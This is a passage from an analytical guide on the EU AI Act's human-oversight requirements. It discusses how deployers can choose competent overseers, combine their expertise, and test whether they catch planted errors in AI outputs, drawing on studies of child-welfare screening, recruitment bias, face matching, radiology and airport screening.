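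When the tool displayed a score between 11 and 15, staff sent almost 60% of the families whose scores were too low for investigation, compared with around 30% of the others. Among the families they then visited, social workers opened a case for more than half of those with underestimated scores and 15% of the rest. The staff had apparently picked out families who needed help, although the score did not show it.

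Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. If the tool put a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, it labelled an investigation "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline one. They ordered an investigation in 66% of all cases with this label, and in 57% of those that had it by mistake.

De-Arteaga and colleagues give possible reasons for the staff's success besides their experience of the work. The staff heard what the caller said, and they had time to read the county's records, which they could open and which still contained the correct data. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and the researchers ask whether people hired later would do as well. The tool displayed a score without any explanation. A list of its inputs might have revealed the fault, or it might have persuaded staff that they didn't need to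 open the records.

The study had no group of novices, so it cannot separate expertise from these other advantages. Staff may also have noticed nothing wrong with the scores and simply given more weight to the call and the records. They did not ignore the tool altogether. After it was introduced, they sent for investigation 71% of the cases that met the mandatory threshold when scored with the correct data, up from 58% before.

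In this study, "wrong" also means only that the displayed score differed from the one the tool should have produced, which was itself just a prediction about the family. The results show that staff could make up for bad data, but they don't show that staff could predict harm to children better than a tool that worked properly.

For a deployer, staff's access to the records matters as much as their experience. An equally experienced person who saw only the score would have had no information with which to correct it. The same is true of a benefits lawyer who reviews a recommendation without the medical report.

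### Looking up what one doesn't know

An overseer without the right expertise could try to look things up. She could learn what a *licence de droit* is from a minute's web search, if she thought to search for it. Results on GPQA, a set of science questions, suggest that searching works much less well for hard problems.

GPQA (Rein et al., 2024) contains 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports how people scored. Specialists who had or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting questions they later identified as flawed. Highly skilled people from outside the field got only 34% right, despite having unrestricted web access and spending more than half an hour on average. Random guessing would get 25% right. If everyone either knew the answer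 or guessed at random, the outsiders knew about 12% of the answers and the specialists about 53%.

The question writers made the questions hard to answer with a web search, so the gap is probably wider than it would be in everyday casework. Answering a question is also different from checking an answer that a system has already given. But some oversight does involve questions that are hard to answer by searching. A clerk who reviews a disability claim involving a rare condition may need to combine a legal test with several medical facts, and she may not know enough to choose the right search terms.

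An overseer without domain expertise could now ask a chatbot to help check an AI system's output. GPT-4 answered 39% of the hardest GPQA questions correctly when the set came out, and later models have done much better. The chatbot might well be right, but the overseer would be comparing two outputs without the expertise to judge either.

The specialists' results are also a reason not to define expertise too broadly, because the outsiders were highly skilled and their skill helped them little. A labour lawyer is not automatically competent to review disability claims, and a recruiter who knows French degrees may know nothing about Polish ones.

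### Discrimination and professional prejudice

The fundamental rights that oversight should protect include freedom from discrimination. In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals correct discriminatory advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed addition or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well at the addition or repaid a lot of the loan.

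One group decided without AI. Another saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. A third saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men strongly and Germans less so. The researchers told this third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women over comparable men, but those who used the generic AI favoured men and also discriminated against Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised the study for the Commission, concluded that human oversight "alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination".

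The experiment does not show that expertise is useless against discrimination, because it had no comparison group of laypeople, who might have done worse. Recruiters also have no special skill at judging who can add numbers quickly. Most participants would have earned more by always following the AI, even the discriminatory one, so they had no financial reason to correct it. Some real workplaces have similar incentives. In interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, the researchers found that these professionals put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted.

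Professionals also had their own biases. Germans tended to prefer German applicants and Italians preferred Italian ones, and these preferences affected their choices as much with an AI as without one. Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that some professionals overrode the fair AI to follow their own preferences. Overriding a fair AI for that reason is discriminatory.

De-Arteaga and colleagues cite an analysis of bail decisions in which Kentucky judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, which contributed to a wider racial gap in detention. They also cite research on sentencing in Maryland, where people had miscalculated some recommended sentences. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to accept ones for violent offences that were mistakenly too low. An expert may thus catch errors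 in one direction more reliably than in the other.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports that biased AI recommendations changed people's decisions in a résumé-screening experiment with 528 participants.

Prejudice is especially hard to catch when a whole profession shares it. A tool that learned from recruiters' past decisions may mark down applicants with career gaps, and an experienced recruiter may agree because she has always done the same. In signal detection terms, her sensitivity (d′) to this error is close to zero, since unfair outputs look no worse to her than fair ones. It could even be negative, meaning she would challenge fair outputs more often than unfair ones.

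More years in the job may not correct the belief. A radiologist can sometimes learn from a biopsy that she misread a scan, but a recruiter who never hires people with career gaps doesn't find out how well they would have done the job. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained of a similar lack of feedback and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A rule that recruiters must disregard maternity leave can correct an error that their own judgment would have missed.

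### Misread facts, forecasts and impressions

Relying on an expert is most justified when the system has got a checkable fact or a professional rule wrong. The colleague who recruited in France can point to the degree on the Lyon candidate's CV, much as the hotline staff could compare a score with the records behind it.

He has less basis for judging forecasts. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that people can be expected to notice when an image classifier calls a dog a cat, but are less reliable at judging which students will succeed or which defendants will appear in court. Suppose the tool has read a CV correctly and ranks the candidate 20th, while he would have put her 12th. He is weighing the same facts differently, and the radiology results give little reason to assume that his way is better. He may still be right if he knows something about the job that isn't in the tool's data,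 for example that it involves dealing with French courts.

The overseer's impression of a candidate's character is the hardest case. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed believed they could judge "soft" qualities better than an AI, and an interview can reveal things that a CV does not. But the experiment didn't test that belief, and such impressions can also reflect a preference for people like oneself. If the only reason the overseer can give for moving a candidate down is that she would not fit in, the company should check the override for discrimination before accepting it.

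## Choosing overseers and combining their skills

The deployer has to find people with the knowledge listed in the competence profile, and one person rarely has all of it. The colleague who recruited in France could deal with misread French degrees, but he may not know how to tell whether a gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates is just chance.

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has published a non-binding guide to human oversight that suggests a structure including business managers, technicians, lawyers and auditors. In its example of a system that grants social aid, the officials responsible for the aid check the system against aid policy, while technicians follow the same information from a technical angle. AESIA also writes that the people who work with a high-risk system must have proper training in "the business process supported by the system", because they make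 the final decision. This training goes beyond AI literacy, but it may still fall short of a professional's judgment.

### One expert, a team or a referral system

The simplest arrangement is to train one domain expert on the system and have her review every case, using both kinds of knowledge at once. This works well when there are few cases, all in one field. But experts are expensive, somebody has to replace her when she is ill, and she is unlikely to notice a pattern of bias while reading one file at a time.

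A team can split the work, so that one person reviews cases and another monitors the combined figures. The monitor may see that the system has begun to reject more claimants with mental illness, but she can't tell which of them deserved the benefit. Her findings must also reach a manager who has the power to suspend the system. Article 26(5), as shown in Osborne Clarke's redline, requires a deployer to suspend a system if the deployer has reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk, as the Act defines that term. The deployer must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay.

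The monitor may also need sensitive data, since she cannot compare results across ethnic groups without knowing people's ethnicity. The new Article 4a(2) allows deployers of high-risk systems to process such data exceptionally, if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases and they apply the required safeguards. It does not require them to look for bias.

Referral is cheaper than having an expert review everything. A generalist checks all the outputs and sends doubtful cases to an expert, but the generalist must first notice that a case is doubtful. The table uses the same invented system, which produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and the same generalist (d′ of 1) and expert (d′ of 2.5). It assumes that the expert judges referred cases as accurately as any others.

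| Arrangement | Files the expert opens | Errors corrected, of 50 | Right outputs wrongly changed, of 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert reviews everything | 1,000 | 39 | 38 |
| The generalist refers cases (c = 1) | 79 | 12 | 3 |
| The generalist refers cases more readily (c = 0.5) | 176 | 19 | 6 |

Referral saves most of the expert's time and prevents most of the wrong changes, because both the generalist and the expert must object before a change is made. But even the more suspicious generalist refers only 25 of the 50 errors, so even a perfect expert could correct at most 25. The other 25 look normal to the generalist, as the Lyon candidate's file did to the Dublin recruiter.

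A deployer can reduce this weakness with fixed rules, such as sending every case that involves a foreign degree to a named colleague. The expert should also review a random sample of the cases that the generalist did not refer. In the last row, 100 such cases would contain about three errors on average. Reviewing the sample would correct few errors, but it would show the deployer what the generalist was missing and which new rules to add.

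Software can also refer to people only the cases in which it reports low confidence. That would not have helped the candidate from Lyon, because the tool recorded "no degree" without any sign of uncertainty.

### Mammograms in a hospital

Suppose a hospital buys software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms used to screen for breast cancer. A radiologist who regularly reads mammograms should review each result. It would be unsafe to let someone who takes the images but has never learned to read them decide which results to refer to a radiologist, because she would not recognize a cancer that the software had missed.

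The radiologist must also know the software's limits, including whether the provider tested it on women with breast implants or on the hospital's model of scanner. She should record her own assessment before she sees the software's marks, since wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment. If she and the software disagree in a way that affects the patient's care, a second breast radiologist should read the images without knowing either opinion.

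A medical physicist or data analyst can monitor how many women the hospital recalls for further tests, by month and by scanner. A jump in recalls after a software update would show up quickly, but a rise in missed cancers would take longer to detect. Suppose 30 of the 5,000 women have cancer and the software misses three of the 30 in an average year. Even if nothing changed, it would miss six or more about one year in fourteen, so a single bad year would be weak evidence that the software had become less accurate. The hospital might also learn of some missed cancers only months later. Several hospitals using the same software could detect a decline sooner by pooling their figures.

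The hospital can hire much of this expertise from outside. Overseers do not have to be employees, so radiologists could read the images remotely, and a university could analyse the figures. But the Act also requires overseers to have support and authority, so a remote reader needs the patient's earlier images and the power to order a recall.

If the hospital can't find a qualified reader, it should not use the software. It should also not use it on patients whom the instructions for use exclude. If its radiologists have time to look properly only at the marked images, the software in effect determines which women receive a radiologist's attention, and the cancers it misses are in the unmarked images.

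### CV ranking at a small firm

Suppose a 30-person firm that makes water pumps wants to use a CV-ranking tool to hire a maintenance engineer. It has no recruitment specialist, but Article 26(2) does not exempt small firms.

The production manager is probably the best overseer. She supervises engineers and would recognise that six years in a ship's engine room is relevant experience. She needs to learn how the tool reads and scores CVs, and which reasons for rejecting someone are unlawful. The office manager can help by comparing the extracted records with the CVs, since spotting a wrong date doesn't require engineering knowledge.

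The firm can get the remaining expertise from outside. An employment lawyer can check the selection criteria before the tool applies them and advise on cases such as a career gap for maternity leave. National information centres in the ENIC-NARIC network advise on foreign qualifications. Punzi and colleagues also point to FINDHR, an EU project on discrimination in recruitment software, which has guidelines and training programmes for human resources staff. The firm cannot test for bias with a few dozen applicants, so it should ask the provider for results across all the provider's customers.

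The firm could also hire a recruitment agency. An agency that runs its own tool and sends the firm a shortlist is probably the deployer, because it uses the system under its own authority. As the deployer, it would have to supply the competent overseer. If the firm logs in to the tool and sets the criteria itself, it may well be a deployer too.

For a single vacancy, the firm may not need the tool. Reading 60 CVs at five minutes each takes five hours, and overseeing the tool properly could take nearly as long. With 400 applicants, reading everything would take about 33 hours, so the tool would save a lot of time, but only if most low-ranked CVs went unread. Suppose the production manager reads the top 30 and a random 40 of the other 370, and the tool has misread 12 of those 370. There is about a 75% chance that her sample includes at least one of the 12. If she recognises the error, she can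 search for similar cases. Otherwise, all 12 applicants lose their chance.

Applicants could do some of this checking themselves. Article 26(11) requires the firm to tell them that it is using the tool, and the firm could show them the extracted record when it does. The candidate from Lyon would correct "no degree" immediately. If the tool doesn't display that record, or if neither the firm nor its advisers can judge the qualifications the job calls for, the firm should read the CVs itself.

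### Two people for each biometric match

Article 14(5) sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. According to Recital 73, this is because an incorrect match can have significant consequences for a person. The two can come from different organisations, and one can be the person who operates the system. An automatic record of each verification in the system's logs may be enough documentation.

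According to the European Commission's *Recital 17* page, the rule covers systems that identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing them with a reference database. It does not cover systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as face recognition that unlocks a phone.

If the law lets a casino use a system that compares visitors' faces with a list of people barred from gambling, the casino would normally have to follow the rule. AESIA's guide could mislead the casino, because the guide reserves the word "identification" for searches of a whole population and calls a search within a limited group "recognition". The Act's definition of identification requires a database but sets no minimum size for it.

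The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A police force therefore cannot exempt itself just because it is short of staff. Where the exception applies, Article 26(2) still requires a competent overseer. Article 26(10) also prohibits law enforcement authorities from making a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on the output of a system that searches recorded images. Article 5(3) has a similar rule for live identification.

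How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. If each wrongly confirms a share p of false matches, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

share of false matches that both confirm = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two reviewers each wrongly confirm 20% of false matches and their errors are independent, both confirm 4% of false matches (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both confirm 12% (0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12). If each reviewer also wrongly rejects 5% of true matches, and these errors are independent, both confirm only about 90% of true matches (0.95 × 0.95), so requiring two confirmations makes the deployer lose about 10% of them.

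| Reviewers | False matches confirmed | True matches lost |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 5% |
| Two, independent errors | 4% | 10% |
| Two, errors correlated at 0.5 | 12% | 7% |

The difference matters most when the system raises many false alarms. Suppose 900 of a system's 1,000 matches are false. One reviewer would confirm 180 false matches and 95 true ones, so about a third of the confirmed matches would be right. With two reviewers, about 71% would be right if their errors were independent, but 46% if their errors were correlated.

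Two people looking at the same blurred photograph will make some of the same mistakes. The software's answer can also bias both of them in the same direction. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* cites experiments in which people judged two faces as more alike when the software had declared a match. Telling reviewers to ignore the software may not help, because people in another experiment took its answer into account despite that instruction.

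The Act does not say whether the second reviewer may know what the first decided, but the word "separately" would mean little if the second reviewer could just endorse a colleague's answer. The deployer should hide each reviewer's decision from the other until both have recorded one, and hide the system's similarity score as well. Both will still know that the system proposed the match, so their errors are unlikely to be fully independent.

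### Trained examiners and people with a gift for faces

The 20% error rate in the example is realistic for ordinary reviewers. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports that average observers make errors in 10–30% of face comparisons, depending on the test, but that some people are almost perfect and others barely beat chance.

A short course doesn't seem to turn a poor reviewer into a good one. Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, tested courses that agencies use to train their staff. Two one-hour online courses did not improve students' accuracy. A half-day course did not improve the accuracy of 204 staff at an Australian government agency either, although 93% of them thought they had improved. A three-day course for British police staff brought small gains that varied between tests. Many organisations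 treat attendance at such a course as proof of competence.

Forensic facial examiners, who compare faces for police investigations and courts, have long training and mentoring. Super-recognisers are very accurate without training because they have an exceptional natural ability with faces. Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, compared both groups on 20 difficult pairs of photographs from a professional test. The score is the chance of rating a random same-person pair as more likely to match than a random different-person pair, so guessing gives 50%.

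| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| 19 forensic laboratories, answering as teams | 97.4% |
| 16 forensic examiners | 91.0% |
| 37 super-recognisers | 88.0% |
| 10 face-recognition algorithms | 87.6% |
| 106 novices | 76.2% |

The examiners, super-recognisers and algorithms did not differ significantly. But the examiners reported spending an average of 8.7 hours on the test, compared with 1.1 hours for the super-recognisers. Nearly a third of the super-recognisers' errors were confident claims that two different people were the same person, while the examiners made no such errors. The examiners answered "inconclusive" 9.1% of the time, which the super-recognisers almost never did.

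The test contained only seven pairs of different people, so it measures these errors roughly. Still, the results suggest that an examiner is the safer choice for confirming a match that could lead to an arrest, while a super-recogniser is well suited to searching quickly through many faces. Towler and colleagues propose that super-recognisers screen the system's matches and pass likely ones to examiners, but they have not tested this arrangement.

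The laboratories' high score is encouraging for a rule that requires two people, though nobody knows how each team reached its answers. Averaging the independent ratings of two or three experts raised accuracy to a similar level. Article 14(5) instead requires both reviewers to confirm the match, so a confident reviewer cannot outvote a doubtful one. A deployer that can't hire examiners can test its own staff and choose the best. *Selecting police super-recognisers* reports that people chosen by standard tests were about as accurate as professional examiners on a range of tasks.

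### When the system is better than its overseers

Some systems, like the chest X-ray classifier that Agarwal and colleagues studied, already outperform most of the people available to check them. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, reviewed earlier face-matching experiments and found none in which people with AI advice outperformed the AI alone. A likely reason is that people fail to correct the system's rare errors and overturn some of its correct decisions, as participants did in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*.

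A deployer that selects its reviewers by test may still find people who can match a system that beats the average person. In an experiment by Kokje and colleagues, 94 people recruited from universities compared pairs of faces with and without predictions from an algorithm that was right about 93% of the time. Without its help, 30 of them were more accurate than the algorithm. Some of the 30 were probably lucky, because each person judged only 48 pairs without help.

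A person who is less accurate than the system can also catch its errors if she makes different ones. Suppose a system is wrong in 2% of yes-or-no cases, an overseer working alone is wrong in 10%, and their errors are independent. They disagree in 11.6% of cases, and the system is right in about 84% of those, so she would add errors if she overrode it whenever they disagreed. But a disagreement raises the chance that the system is wrong from 2% to about 16%, which is a good reason to get more evidence or ask a second expert.

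Research on face comparison offers some evidence that people and algorithms make different errors. Towler and colleagues found that, for photographs of different people, algorithms tended to give higher similarity ratings to the pairs that humans rated least similar. Averaging human and algorithm ratings produced the highest scores. However, the researchers used a formula to combine the ratings, and people who combine the evidence in their heads may do much worse.

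An overseer can also make checks that do not require her to outperform the system at its task. She can confirm that a scan belongs to the right patient and that the system's instructions for use cover someone like him. She may have information that the system lacks, for example that the man it identified in Dublin was in hospital in Cork that day. She can also ask whether the law allows the decision, which a more accurate prediction would not answer.

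For such systems, competence partly means judging when to rely on the output. The overseer needs domain knowledge as well as AI literacy, to recognise an unusual patient or understand why a missing test matters. Somebody independent of the provider must also compare the system's outputs with reliable answers, separately for different groups, because a system that is better than radiologists on average may be worse than they are for women with implants. The overseer who reviews cases needs to know the results, but does not have to make the comparison herself.

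Article 14(5) requires two people to verify each remote biometric match unless an exception applies, even if the system has a good record and compares faces better than either of them.

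## Testing whether an overseer catches errors

A deployer can test whether its overseers catch errors by planting some in the system's outputs. AESIA suggests in its December 2025 guide that a high-risk system could include a "forced error" mode, which generates some wrong outputs so that the deployer can analyse how people respond to them.

The provider builds the mode and describes it in the manuals. The deployer uses it before the system goes into service and as a training exercise, with the kinds of data and cases that people will meet at work. AESIA wants the mode to be available only in test environments, because a deliberate error in live work could lead to a real mistake.

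In the guide's first example, the system controlling an insulin pump detects abnormal blood values and proposes the wrong dose for the patient. The doctor must notice this, mark the dose as wrong and enter the correct one. In the second, a system that assesses applications for social aid proposes a range of payments that does not fit a family's income and needs. The official must reject the range and supply the right one.

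AESIA presents the mode as a measure against automation bias, but both examples also test domain expertise. An official who knew nothing about the aid rules might reject the proposed range out of general suspicion, but she could not say what the family should receive.

The guide does not explain how many errors to include, how to score the responses, what score is good enough or how to account for people who reject everything. A deployer therefore needs a seeded-error test, which mixes outputs known to be wrong with correct ones to see which errors the overseer catches.

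### Building the test

The errors used in the test should come from the competence profile. For the Dublin company, they might include misread foreign degrees, wrong dates and experience that the tool undervalues. The company can run old CVs through the tool and keep the ones it gets wrong, or write new CVs that trigger the same mistakes. Editing the output by hand is riskier, because if someone changes "degree" to "no degree" but leaves the candidate's score at 81, the recruiter may spot the contradiction without knowing anything about French degrees.

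Specialists must settle the right answers before anyone takes the test. Two of them should judge each case separately, without seeing the tool's output, since it could mislead them as well. If they still disagree after discussing a case, the company should leave it out of the score. This makes some errors, such as a debatable ranking, hard to test for.

The overseer should take the test under her normal working conditions, with the usual screen and time per case and the same freedom to look things up or ask a colleague. The company should also give her a whole ranked list. If it hands her 100 files to open one by one, it will learn whether she recognises a misread degree when she looks at it, but not whether she would have opened the file of the candidate ranked 140th.

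For each output, the company records whether she challenged it, what she thought was wrong and what she would replace it with. The company can then calculate her catch rate and false-challenge rate, and from these d′ and c. Her reasons matter too, because a recruiter who challenges the Lyon candidate's record over an odd date format has found the right file by luck.

The pass mark should depend on how much harm a missed error would do. Suppose the tool processes 1,000 CVs a year and gets 50 wrong. If the company decides that no more than ten of these errors may get past the recruiter, she must catch at least 80%. The company also needs to limit how often she challenges correct outputs. At a rate of 10%, she would challenge 95 of the 950 correct outputs, and rechecking them at ten minutes each would take a colleague about 16 hours a year. The limit should be stricter if her challenges change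 the ranking without a second check.

An average catch rate isn't enough for the insulin pump, because missing a tenfold overdose may kill the patient, while missing a slightly low dose probably will not. The hospital could require doctors to catch every dangerous dose in the test and accept a lower rate for minor errors.

A deployer should set its pass mark before seeing any results. In their 2025 paper on testing compliance with oversight requirements, Langer and colleagues warn that, without concrete standards, an organisation could defend almost any form of oversight in hindsight as the best possible.

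### How many errors a test needs

Suppose the recruiter catches 16 of 20 planted errors. Her score is 80%, exactly the pass mark, but she might have caught 13 or 19 of a different 20. A Wilson interval shows which long-run catch rates are reasonably compatible with her result:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of errors she caught, n is the number of planted errors, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

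| Errors caught | Score | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 38–96% |
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58–92% |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 67–89% |
| 160 of 200 | 80% | 74–85% |

With 20 errors in the test, the company can't tell a recruiter who misses 40% of them from one who misses 10%. With 50, the confidence interval for the recruiter's catch rate is narrower but still includes rates well below the pass mark. Halving the interval's width would take about 200 errors.

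The number of errors also affects how often the test passes people who should fail. The next table shows how likely overseers with different long-run catch rates are to reach a pass mark of 80%.

| Long-run catch rate | Chance of catching at least 16 of 20 | Chance of catching at least 40 of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 70% | 24% | 8% |
| 80% | 63% | 58% |
| 90% | 96% | 99% |

A recruiter with a catch rate of 70% has about a one-in-four chance of passing the shorter test. If the company lets her take three such tests, with new cases each time, her chance of passing at least one rises to 56%. The company should therefore combine the results of all her attempts instead of counting only the best one. A recruiter whose catch rate is exactly 80% will fail either test quite often, so a deployer that wants to be fair to borderline candidates should give them more cases before it decides.

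The result for a single type of error is even less certain. If only four of the 20 errors are misread French degrees and the recruiter catches all four, the interval for that type runs from 51% to 100%. The company has therefore learned little about how reliably the recruiter catches the error that lost the Lyon candidate her chance.

Small tests are more useful for ruling people out than for approving them. If someone catches two of ten errors, the 95% confidence interval for her detection rate is 6–51%, which is reason enough not to let her review cases alone. If she catches all ten, the interval is 72–100%, so she may still miss more than a quarter of errors in the long run.

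If 5% of the tool's outputs are wrong, a realistic test with 50 errors needs 1,000 CVs, which would take the recruiter about 83 hours at five minutes each. The company could cut this to about eight hours by making half of the outputs wrong, but errors would then be ten times as common as they are in the recruiter's work.

### Why a good score can mislead

People tend to miss rare things more often than common ones. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. If overseers behaved the same way, someone who caught 93% of errors in a test where half the outputs were wrong would catch only 70% with a system that was wrong once in a hundred cases.

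How often each type of error occurs may matter as well as the overall error rate. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) used data from a game in which players look for illegal items in luggage, and found that detection rose with the logarithm of how often an item appeared. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A recruiter might likewise catch the tool's common mistakes and miss a kind that she sees once a year.

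*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites research in which trained radiologists and airport security officers also missed more targets when these were rare. It adds that, in some circumstances, people get used to answering "nothing there" and do it too quickly. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and attribute most of the misses to mind wandering. If they are right, an overseer whose mind wanders in the fourth hour of an ordinary afternoon will catch fewer errors then than in a one-hour test in a quiet room.

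Most of this research concerns quick visual searches. An official reading a benefits file works more slowly and has to reason about what she finds, so the exact percentages probably don't apply to her. But she too has less reason to keep looking if the last 200 recommendations were right. A deployer should either test with a realistic error rate or treat the score from a test with many errors as the best the overseer is likely to do in practice.

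The errors in a test may also be too easy to catch. A doctor only has to be paying attention to notice a dose ten times the normal amount, but she needs the skill her job requires to notice that a dose suitable for most patients is wrong for one with failing kidneys. Test designers tend to pick errors they can describe clearly, and these are often the easiest to see. Complaints and rechecked old cases are a better source, because they include errors that somebody has already missed.

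Overseers may also try harder when they know someone is testing them. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, mention an experiment in which filming people while they searched improved their detection overall, although they still missed rare targets more often than common ones. A deployer should tell its overseers that it sometimes plants errors, though not when, and explain what it does with the results, which are personal data. But if it follows AESIA's advice and uses forced errors only in a test environment, overseers will usually know they are in that environment.

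### What airports do

Airports test security screeners during real work with threat image projection, which inserts fictitious threats into the X-ray images the screeners check. The equipment can add a weapon to the image of a passenger's real bag or show an image of a bag that does not exist.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) sets detailed rules for this equipment, and the Commission's 2025 amendment left them unchanged. The screener must get no hint that a fictitious threat is coming. After she responds or fails to respond, the equipment displays a message showing whether she caught or missed it. It also displays a message if she responds when it has projected nothing. Each screener logs in with a unique identifier, and the equipment must be able to store individual results for at least 12 months.

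Other rules keep the test realistic. Threats must not always appear in the same part of the image, and a screener should not see the same fictitious bag twice within 12 months. National authorities must regularly check that the projected threats are realistic and relevant and that the image libraries are up to date.

Screeners must also pass formal tests. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) tightened the rules from 1 January 2026. To certify a screener, the authority must confirm that she has completed her training and "possesses the necessary competencies to perform assigned functions to an acceptable level". The AI Act requires overseers to be competent but does not require anyone to test them.

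To get a first certificate, an X-ray equipment operator must pass a theory test or panel interview, a practical test and a standardised image test. The image test must vary in difficulty and cover every category of prohibited article relevant to the job. Recertification is similar, but an evaluation of performance at work can replace the practical test. Screeners who do not recertify within a reasonable time, normally no more than three months, lose their security entitlements.

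A training institute that certifies screeners on the authority's behalf must be independent of the companies that employ them and of the instructors who train them. An instructor may sometimes run the practical test, but the authority must approve the test and evaluate the results. A deployer under the AI Act has no such outside examiner. It would save money if its existing staff passed, so someone other than their trainer or manager should at least write the test.

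Even a well-regulated testing system may not produce people who catch nearly everything. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners and 30% for radiologists. These are its highest figures, not averages, and they do not show how screeners would have performed without projected threats.

Planting threats might help screeners find real ones, because it makes threats seem more common. Becker and colleagues tested this with 102 students who looked for a letter T among L shapes. Only a tenth of the ordinary displays contained a T. Students found more of these Ts when the researchers added 50 displays with known answers and gave feedback on them. This was true both when the added displays formed a block in the middle of the task, with a T in half of them, and when they were spread throughout, with a T in all of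 them. The students did not raise significantly more false alarms.

In a second experiment, students looked for two letters, and how much they improved at finding each one depended on how often it appeared in the planted displays. A company that planted only French degrees might therefore make its recruiters better at spotting misread French degrees but not misread Polish ones. The later experiments suggested that students improved because the targets seemed more common, not because of the feedback alone.

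Other findings are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of several remedies tried in earlier research, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare ones, and the bursts also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting extra cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen the images. *What improves people's ability to detect rare targets*, a guide from CREST, a British centre for security research, warns that projected threats may not yet look real enough to make screeners think threats are more common.

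Airport screening is nevertheless a useful precedent because it shows that an organisation can test people at work, record each person's results and act on them. According to a US Government Accountability Office report cited by Becker and colleagues, screeners whose monthly performance falls below a standard must take remedial training. Adding up results over a month or a year also makes small samples less of a problem. A company that planted one error a week would have about 50 results for a recruiter after a year, without taking her away from her work for days.

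AESIA advises keeping forced errors out of live work, but a deployer might be able to copy this practice if it limits the danger. Airports do so by telling the screener immediately that the threat was fictitious. The Dublin company could similarly add an invented applicant to the list and remove him before anyone draws up the shortlist. It should not give a real applicant a false record, because she could lose the job if someone forgot to correct it. A hospital should never plant a wrong dose for a real patient. An invented patient in a separate test system would be much safer, even if the doctor guesses that it is a test.

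Everyone agrees that a gun in a bag is a threat, and many airports can use the same library of images. Deployers of an AI system, by contrast, often have to decide what counts as an error and write the test cases themselves. A provider could save them much of this work by supplying a library of real errors its system has made. It would need to add new cases regularly and keep the answers secret, because overseers might otherwise learn to recognise the test cases instead of learning to catch errors.

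### Checklists or tests

Many organisations will prefer a checklist, because it is cheaper and auditors know how to use one. Langer and colleagues give examples of what an auditor could check: whether the overseer has been told about automation bias and adequately trained on the system's limits, and whether there is a stop button. They accept that such lists are practical, but warn that an organisation may tick every item without having effective oversight. No list could be complete either, since one could always add requirements about an overseer's skills or working hours.

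An alternative is to observe overseers for a set period and measure whether they detect errors, intervene when necessary and override wrong decisions accurately. This would show directly whether oversight works, but it requires people who can design and interpret such studies, such as psychologists or specialists in human-computer interaction. The results may not apply to another workplace, and a new version of the system or a change of staff may require another test. Reliable conclusions about a particular design, such as a new way of explaining outputs, often require several studies.

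Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for instance by adding an empirical test when the checklist result is not clear enough. But a checklist can give a clear result and still be wrong. The Dublin recruiter would pass all three example items, so her answers would not prompt the company to test whether she can recognise a misread degree.

It would be safer to decide whether to test overseers by the harm a missed error could do. A hospital should test the doctors who approve insulin doses even if its paperwork is perfect. A checklist is still useful for things a test measures poorly, such as whether an overseer has the authority to reject an output or enough time for each case on a normal day.

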